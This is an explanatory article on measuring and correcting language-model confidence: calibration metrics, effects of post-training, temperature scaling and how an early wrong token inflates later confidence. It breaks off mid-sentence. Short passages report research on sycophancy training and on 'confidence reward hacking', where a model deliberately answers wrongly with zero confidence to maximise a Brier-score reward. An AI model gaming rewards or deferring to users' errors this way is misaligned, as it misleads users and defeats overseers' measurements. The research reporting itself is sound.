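# Language model confidence after an earlier error: calibration, error propagation and corrections

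## Token probabilities and how calibration is measured

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the extended text.

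Researchers often use token probabilities to measure confidence, reasoning that a model is more likely to be right where it gave its own words high probabilities. The study of such measures is called uncertainty quantification. These probabilities can mislead because each one is conditional on the prefix (the prompt and all tokens already generated). If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then describes the harbour, the words about the harbour may receive very high probabilities because they fit Sydney, making the whole answer look more certain than it should. How often this happens, when models recover from it and how to correct the confidence are open research questions. Answering them requires knowing what the probabilities measure and how to check them against the facts.

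### From logits to a sequence probability

The last layer of the model outputs one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the sum over all tokens:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their exponentials would be about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, rounded to two decimal places. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the calculation is the same.

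Each result is a conditional probability: it holds for this prefix and no other. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the conditional probabilities of its tokens, following the chain rule of probability theory. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, start from this product. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens it reads

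P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The equation gives the exact probability that the model, sampling from its own distribution, would write this string of tokens. It does not measure whether the string is true.

Programs usually store the natural logarithm of each probability, called the "logprob", because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many small numbers. A logprob of −0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99, and a logprob of −1.2 to about 0.30.

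### Attention weights

Several methods for correcting a model's confidence need to know which earlier tokens a new token depends on, and they look for this in the attention weights. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, compute for the current position a list of numbers known as a query, q, and for every token in the prefix a list of the same length known as a key. With the keys stacked in a matrix K, and d standing for the length of each list, the weights are

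α = softmax(K q / √d)

An earlier token whose key resembles the query gets a large weight. The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the prefix, and the model combines information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Each layer has many "heads" that do this in parallel, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 separate weights for a single pair of tokens.

Raw attention weights are a noisy record of which tokens mattered. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, use these weights to trace answers back to the tokens behind them, but found that they had to clean the weights first. Models overweight the most recent tokens regardless of meaning, and some give a disproportionate share to the marker that opens the text. Li and colleagues scale down the weights on recent tokens, set the weight on the opening marker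 to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They also keep only the heads that concentrate on a few tokens, since a head that spreads its weight evenly carries little information. Even after this cleaning, a large weight is evidence that a head drew on a token, but it doesn't prove that the token changed the output.

### Scores for a whole answer

A user who wants one number per answer has to combine the token probabilities. The most direct choice is the sequence probability, P(y | x). Vashurin and colleagues use 1 − P(y | x) as an uncertainty score, while Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use −log P(y | x). The two scores rank answers in the same order.

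Perplexity corrects for length. It is exp(−(1/n) log P(y | x)), which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means the model was completely certain at every step, and a model that gave each token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Goloburda and colleagues use the logarithm of perplexity, which again leaves the order unchanged. Mean token probability is the ordinary average of the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

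Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step. The entropy of one step is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and the score averages this over the answer. It distinguishes cases that the other scores treat alike. For example, when the chosen token has a probability of 0.30, the entropy is 0.61 if one other token has the remaining 0.70, and 3.83 if a hundred other tokens share it equally.

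The table below uses invented numbers to show how these scores behave. Every token has a probability of 0.99, except for a single guessed name in each of two answers, which has a probability of 0.30. The 0.99 figure is plausible, since Li and colleagues observe that models typically give the tokens they select probabilities above 0.99.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Mean token probability | Perplexity |
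|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, no guess | 0.818 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 20 tokens, one guess | 0.248 | 0.956 | 1.072 |
| 100 tokens, one guess | 0.111 | 0.983 | 1.022 |
| 200 tokens, no guess | 0.134 | 0.990 | 1.010 |

Averaging token probabilities mostly hides the guess. In the 100-token answer, the guessed name lowers the mean probability from 0.990 to 0.983. Ordinary variation in wording could easily change the mean by more than that, although the name may be the only part of the answer the user asked for. Mean entropy reveals the guess only slightly better. If the guess has an entropy of 1.37 and every other token 0.056, the mean over 100 tokens rises only to 0.069.

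The guess lowers the product, but so does every added token. A 200-token answer with no doubtful words has a product of 0.134, lower than that of the 20-token answer containing a guess. Li and colleagues reject the joint probability of a long response as a confidence measure partly because of this length effect, and partly because most tokens in a reasoning chain (the intermediate steps before the final answer) serve grammar and flow more than the result.

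Scoring one claim at a time partly solves this problem. Vashurin and colleagues describe a version of sequence probability that multiplies only the probabilities of the tokens in one claim, so filler elsewhere neither dilutes nor lowers the score. But those probabilities are still conditioned on all earlier text, including any earlier claim that was wrong.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers given that score are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1, answers with confidence p should have probability p of being correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

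Nobody can check the formal condition exactly, because a finite test contains few or no answers at any one exact value of p. The usual workaround is to sort answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare averages. Here are 20 imaginary answers in three bins of equal width:

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
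| 0.33 to 0.67 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ| = (4/20 × 0.05) + (6/20 × 0.10) + (10/20 × 0.25) = 0.165

So confidence and accuracy differ by 16.5 percentage points on average. Most of that difference comes from the top bin, where confidence was 95% but accuracy was 70%. For uses in which the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.25.

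A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every bar ends on the diagonal. In the example, the bars reach 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70, all below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers, a 5-layer network of an older design and a 110-layer network. The older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

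ECE does not show the direction of the error, so confidence scores that are too low could also produce an ECE of 0.165. It also depends on where the bins begin and end, and errors inside a bin can cancel. If half the answers in a bin are overconfident by 0.2 and the other half are underconfident by 0.2, the bin adds nothing to ECE.

### Ranking

A more serious limitation is that a score can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. This happens if a model gets half its answers right and assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every one. A score can also rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose five correct answers all get 0.99 and five wrong ones all get 0.95. A cut-off at 0.97 separates them, but the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.47.

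The most common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5. The constant confidence of 0.5 also gives 0.5 if ties count as half, and the 0.99-and-0.95 score gives 1.

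The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking through its practical use, which is to throw out the least certain answers. One rejects answers step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of those that remain. Goloburda and colleagues define the ratio as

PRR = (AUC of the score − AUC of random rejection) / (AUC of perfect rejection − AUC of random rejection)

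where AUC is the area under each curve. A single point on the curve shows the idea. Of ten answers, six are correct. Rejecting two at random leaves an expected accuracy of 0.60, and rejecting two wrong ones raises it to 0.75. A score whose two lowest-ranked answers are one wrong and one right leaves five correct out of eight, or 0.625, which is a sixth of the possible gain. PRR does the same for the whole area. Unlike AUROC it needs no strict division into right and wrong, so it also suits translations and summaries with graded quality.

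PRR values from different papers are often not comparable, because authors stop rejecting answers at different points. Goloburda and colleagues reject up to 75% of the answers, while Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, stop at 50%.

By this measure, the simple scores are informative. Goloburda and colleagues asked five models 539 questions with one correct answer each, and the average PRR was 0.580 for sequence probability, 0.556 for perplexity and 0.593 for mean token entropy. The best of the 16 methods, which compares several sampled answers by meaning, reached 0.644. When the questions allowed several correct answers, the three simple scores fell to 0.417, 0.372 and 0.405.

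No simple score is best on every task. In the main comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, which covered eleven datasets, sequence probability and perplexity had almost the same mean PRR (0.336 and 0.334). But perplexity did much better on summaries of chat conversations (0.408 against 0.107), and sequence probability did much better on summaries of news articles (0.329 against 0.076). Mean token entropy had the lowest mean of the three, 0.313, although it was the strongest of them when Goloburda and colleagues asked questions with a single correct answer. A score's result on one kind of text is therefore a weak reason to choose it for another.

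In real data, too, one confidence measure can rank answers better than another but be less well calibrated. In tests of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 61.8% for sequence probability and 58.1% for mean token entropy, so sequence probability ranked answers somewhat better. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 29.0% against 24.7% for mean token entropy.

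Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Vashurin and colleagues say that raw uncertainty scores are good for ranking but may confuse end users, and they propose converting the scores into confidence values. One of their methods takes a held-out set of answers of known quality and sorts them into bins by uncertainty. Each new answer is then given the mean quality of its bin as its confidence. This requires labelled answers that resemble the new ones. It cannot fix a score that ranks answers at random, because every bin would then have about the same mean quality.

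All of these measures require knowing which answers are correct, and for free text this is usually judged by another program. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, about 60% of which used AUROC. In 61 of the papers, software judged correctness, and only 14 of those checked the software against human judgement. Errors by the software affect the best scores most. On trivia questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top-ranked score had an AUROC of 0.92 with human judges, and using good automated judges instead lowered the AUROC by 0.11 on average. The human labels covered only 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but small differences in AUROC between published methods deserve caution.

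### Who can see the numbers

Vashurin and colleagues divide methods into white-box ones, which need the model's internal numbers, and black-box ones, which need only its text. Both kinds work on open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) uses three such models because they give full access to token probabilities.

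Attention weights are available too, but a method that reads them may have to give up some of the speed of modern software. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic implementation of attention builds the full matrix of weights in memory, while faster implementations rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the full matrix has 100 million entries per head and layer.

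Users of the leading commercial models see much less, and access has narrowed over the past year or so. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later reported that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply does not cover the newer Gemini 4.

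OpenAI has also reduced access to token probabilities. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could still get logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning switched off, though some requests for alternative tokens failed. For the current generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists logprobs among the unsupported parameters that developers should leave out. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude models with OpenAI's software, states that the service ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field empty. The same interface also withholds the model's reasoning, so users can't see much of the text on which the probabilities depend.

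Researchers can only use black-box methods on these models, such as comparing several sampled answers or asking the model to state its confidence. Studies of token probabilities have to use open-weight models or older commercial ones. Goloburda and colleagues, for example, tested four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

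## Why token probabilities can misstate the chance of being right

A token probability measures how likely a continuation is, and truth affects it only through the text the model learned from. Models can therefore reproduce a misconception that many writers repeat. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this source of error "garbage in, garbage out".

The probability of a string can also understate the chance of being right, because a model can word the same answer in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and other cities share the remaining 0.10. The model gives the right answer 90% of the time, but its most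 likely string has a probability of only 0.40. Now suppose the same model, when asked for the year of some event, always writes a bare year, with a probability of 0.55 for 1912 and 0.45 for 1913. By sequence probability, the model looks more certain of 1912 than of Paris, but adding up the wordings of each answer gives 0.90 for Paris and 0.55 for 1912.

This problem doesn't arise in multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is a single letter. Many calibration experiments use such tests for that reason, so their results may not hold for longer answers.

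### Why pretraining favours calibration

A base model has had only its initial training, called pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimising this loss should push base models towards calibration.

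Take the set A of all responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let p̂(A) be the total probability the model gives this set, and p(A) the share of the training text that falls in it. The calibration gap is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|. Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s and rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A))

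and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which has size δ. If the model gives the set a probability of 0.8 but only 0.7 of the text belongs there, the slope is 0.1 and a smaller s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s ≈ 0.58, where the set's probability is exactly 0.7. Training should find such a simple adjustment if the network can represent it, so δ should be small by the end.

The argument concerns calibration at a single threshold, which Kalai and colleagues note is a weaker condition than a low ECE. A model that gave every string the same probability would also have a δ of zero, even though it had learned nothing. δ also compares the model with its training text, including any errors in that text.

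Calibration does not prevent mistakes either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which its probabilities fail to separate valid statements from invalid ones, minus some terms that are usually small. One of these terms, δ, measures miscalibration, so a base model that made no errors on unlearnable facts would have to be badly calibrated. Birthdays are their main example of such facts, because no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect base models to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

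### When calibration extends to meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether base models are also calibrated on the meaning of an answer, whatever its wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, for example, the confidence is 0.70. Calibration requires the most common answer to be right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

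Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about loss by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when making its most common meaning more or less likely, depending on its confidence, would not lower the loss. But a model writes one token at a time, so to make all answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to adjust the first token, before any of the answer exists. This is easy only if the network can predict from the question alone how often its answers will have each meaning. They also assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

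The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, but not for models after reinforcement learning or for models that write a reasoning chain, which usually cannot predict their final answer at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident.

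Base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. Their most common answer to school-level problems was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their sampled answers than that accuracy would justify. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated, which gives the theory some support beyond the broad pattern. But users of commercial chatbots seldom meet the conditions the theory covers, because most of those models have had further training and many reason before answering. The theory also concerns the share of 50 sampled answers that agree, which can't be determined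 from the token probabilities of a single answer.

### How post-training can damage calibration

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences between answers and rewards for correct results. The best-known evidence that it can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which plots confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence closely matched accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots.

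Training a model with rewards can make the probability it gives an answer higher than the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes option A right 60% of the time and option B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if training gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model that samples A with a probability of 0.6 averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while one that always chooses A averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

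Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, and their results fit this explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. The third version had also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and was significantly miscalibrated.

Post-training does not always make token probabilities less reliable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Qwen3 models before and after post-training and reports that the post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size. Different post-training recipes and different ways of measuring confidence probably explain part of the disagreement between studies. Knowing whether a model is "base" or "post-trained" is therefore weak evidence about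 how far to trust its probabilities.

The chat format may contribute too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested post-trained models only in this format, so nobody could separate the format's effect from that of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This matters for early errors because when a model continues its own answer, its mistakes always appear as its own output.

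Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

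### An experiment with sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tests whether rewarding it also damages token calibration. Sahoo trained two variants of Qwen3-8B. The control learned from 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The other had 750 steps of reinforcement learning that gave +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. The original model and both variants then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and Sahoo took the probability of the chosen letter as confidence.

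| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The rise of 0.006 is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.38), so "collapse" describes the result poorly. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand. He also argues that sycophancy left a lasting trace, because recalibration later reduced ECE to 0.042 in the sycophantic model and 0.037 in the control. But the starting model's ECE was still 0.060 after the same recalibration, so that reading is doubtful. The experiment covers one model and one training run of each kind, and it does not show whether stronger or longer sycophancy training would do more damage.

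### Asking the model for its confidence

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, for models trained on human preferences, this stated confidence could be more reliable than the underlying token probabilities.

Later results on stated confidence have been mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

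Stated confidence can rank answers well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions, and stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Those figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Stated confidence also varied with the prompt. Across equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers, it changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a 0.8 cut-off.

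A model's stated confidence may depend little on its reasoning, even though it comes after the answer and could reflect doubts about any step. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) provides evidence of this for two models that handle both images and text. The experiments hid growing portions of the text a model had written before stating its confidence. Confidence fell only modestly as more of the text was hidden, and rose again when all of it was hidden. If confidence barely depends on the reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely to lower it much.

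A model's stated confidence can fall while its token probability for the answer rises. In a pilot test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked both measures on 200 trivia questions as a conversation continued. In 172 cases the token probability rose while stated confidence did not, and in 51 of those stated confidence fell. The drop depends on the model, and stated confidence rose in Microsoft's Phi-4.

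### Confidence in the later layers

Some of the calibration seems to arise late in the network's computation. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the final output step to the internal state after each layer. This gives the answer the model would have produced had it stopped there. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE rose until about layer 28 and then fell towards the last layer, while accuracy hardly changed. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models showed similar patterns.

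Joshi and colleagues then averaged the direction in which the last three layers of Phi-2 shifted its internal state. Adding a small amount of this direction lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects, but the result did not hold for Mistral or Llama-2. All the tests used single-token answers, so they can't show whether the later layers correct confidence across a long answer.

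In multilingual tests, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found better calibration at intermediate layers than at the last one. The late correction that Joshi and colleagues describe may therefore depend on the language or the task.

### Temperature scaling and base-model references

The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number τ before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

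A τ above 1 flattens the distribution. In the earlier example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, a τ of 2 lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.87 to 0.67 and raises "Sydney" from 0.12 to 0.24 and "Melbourne" from 0.02 to 0.09. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers choose the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of questions with known answers.

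The best τ for one kind of question may be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions after fitting τ either to similar questions or to Alpaca, a general question-and-answer dataset. The last column shows results for their own method, CALM, which also used Alpaca.

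| Model | Uncorrected | τ from similar questions | τ from Alpaca | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked very well with matching questions, but with Alpaca it made two of the four models worse than no correction. CALM changes the model itself by training it on ordinary answers while adjusting the training loss to make predictions on held-out questions less concentrated. It lowered ECE for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues also report that the Llama and Mistral results varied noticeably between training runs.

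If post-training caused the overconfidence, the base model might give a better estimate of the chance of being right. *BaseCal* (2026) passes the finished answer through the base model and uses the average token probability there as confidence. A version that needs less compute trains a small component to map the post-trained model's internal state to the base model's. Across five datasets and three model families, *BaseCal* reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% without labelled answers. A related method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small Gemma model to correct the confidence of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, lowering its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

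This repair depends on the base model being better calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base-model confidence on five Qwen3 models and found it performed poorly compared with agreement between several sampled answers. Qwen3 is also the family in which post-training appeared to improve calibration.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

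Reinforcement learning can base the reward directly on stated confidence, often using the Brier score. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is smallest when c equals the probability that the answer is right.

A model scored only by the Brier score can earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows how it affected Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the hard questions of a reading test from which the researchers had removed some of the source texts.

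| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward if c = p | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 2p² − p | 9.6% |

The fourth column explains the accuracies. With the doubled penalty, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below one half, so a wrong answer with zero confidence then earns more reward than a real attempt. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy was 54% lower in relative terms on the hard questions but only 16% lower on the easy ones (53.0% instead of 62.7%). This suggests that the model was giving up selectively, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the single penalty, a better chance of being right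 always brings a higher reward, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training for correctness alone.

On mathematics problems, Tan and colleagues found that the model trained only for correctness was clearly overconfident, while the combined reward with the single penalty produced good calibration. They used small models, up to about 4 billion parameters, and questions with definite answers. Rewarding the final answer also does not directly reward the model for recognising which intermediate step was wrong.

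### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The training questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions covered different topics within those fields. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation between their predictions and this probability was 0.73, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers read these predictions from the models' internal states.

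They then asked whether the models had learned to predict accuracy or consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. Consistency equals 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy over the M options. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the predictions followed accuracy. For one Qwen model, they correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialities, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. Across all the models, the further a question was from the training data, the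 more the predictions followed consistency.

Training can therefore teach a model where it tends to fail on familiar material, but this knowledge transfers poorly to new material. The signal that does transfer measures how settled the model's answer is. Yax and colleagues conclude that errors a model makes very consistently may not be detectable from within the model. They tested relatively small models in a compressed form, without reasoning chains, so larger reasoning models might do better.

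### Why rescaling cannot detect a false prefix

Temperature scaling has a further limitation when an answer contains an early mistake. It adjusts each token's probabilities using only the logits for that step. The earlier text influences those logits, but the method has no separate input indicating whether that text is true.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99, with identical logits. Eighty follow a correct prefix, and 98% of the claims they complete are true. The other twenty follow a false prefix, and only 10% of the claims they complete are true. About 80% of all the claims are true, so rescaling can do no better than lower every 0.99 to 0.80. This reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but the confidence is now 18 percentage points too low after a correct prefix and 70 points too high after a false one.

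If a false prefix changes the logits, for instance by spreading probability over more tokens, rescaling can use that difference. If the logits stay the same, even a more flexible formula that uses only the current logits will give the same confidence as it would after a true prefix. The correction then needs other evidence about the earlier text, because a probability conditional on that text isn't enough to determine the unconditional chance of being right.

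## How conditioning on earlier text hides an error

Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B which language has the most speakers in the world without being an official language of the United States. The model answered "Spanish" and then repeated the wording of the question. The answer is wrong because Mandarin has far more speakers, and an automatic comparison with the reference answer scored it 0.0005 out of 1. The model assigned a low probability to "Spanish" but high probabilities to the later tokens, and the uncertainty score computed from these raw probabilities was only 0.06.

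That score presumably averages over the tokens in some way. If it were 1 minus the sequence probability, any first-token probability below 0.94 would have pushed it above 0.06. Averaging dilutes the effect of the one doubtful token. The other tokens' high probabilities are also misleading, because they reflect only how well those tokens fit "Spanish", even though they complete a false statement. Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, which lets doubt about earlier tokens lower confidence in later ones, gave the same answer an uncertainty of 0.75.

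In a 2024 version of the paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues presented an example from Google's Gemma 7b with the same question, wrong opening and pattern of probabilities. They chose it as an illustration, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Conditional and unconditional confidence

A simplified model of text generation shows how large the gap can get. Suppose every token is either right or wrong, and its chance of being right depends only on whether the previous token was right. Let a be the chance that a token is right if the previous one was right, and b the chance if the previous one was wrong. Let p(i) be the unconditional confidence, which is the chance that token i is right given no information about whether the earlier tokens are right.

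The previous token is right with probability p(i − 1) and wrong with probability 1 − p(i − 1). The law of total probability weights the two cases accordingly:

p(i) = a × p(i − 1) + b × (1 − p(i − 1))

Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that a language model supplies only part of this formula. It takes the earlier text as given, so its output at each step corresponds to a. The previous step supplies p(i − 1). The model's output does not include b, so their method has to learn the effect of earlier errors from answers of known quality.

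Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the model gives each later token 0.95. If the chance of returning to the truth after a wrong token is 0.02, the second token is right with probability 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.392. Repeating the calculation gives the other values:

| Token | Raw probability | Unconditional confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.385 |
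| 4 | 0.95 | 0.378 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.39 |

A longer answer widens the gap. After 20 tokens, the average raw probability is 0.92, while the average unconditional confidence has fallen to 0.35.

Subtracting p(i) from a gives the size of the overstatement at any step:

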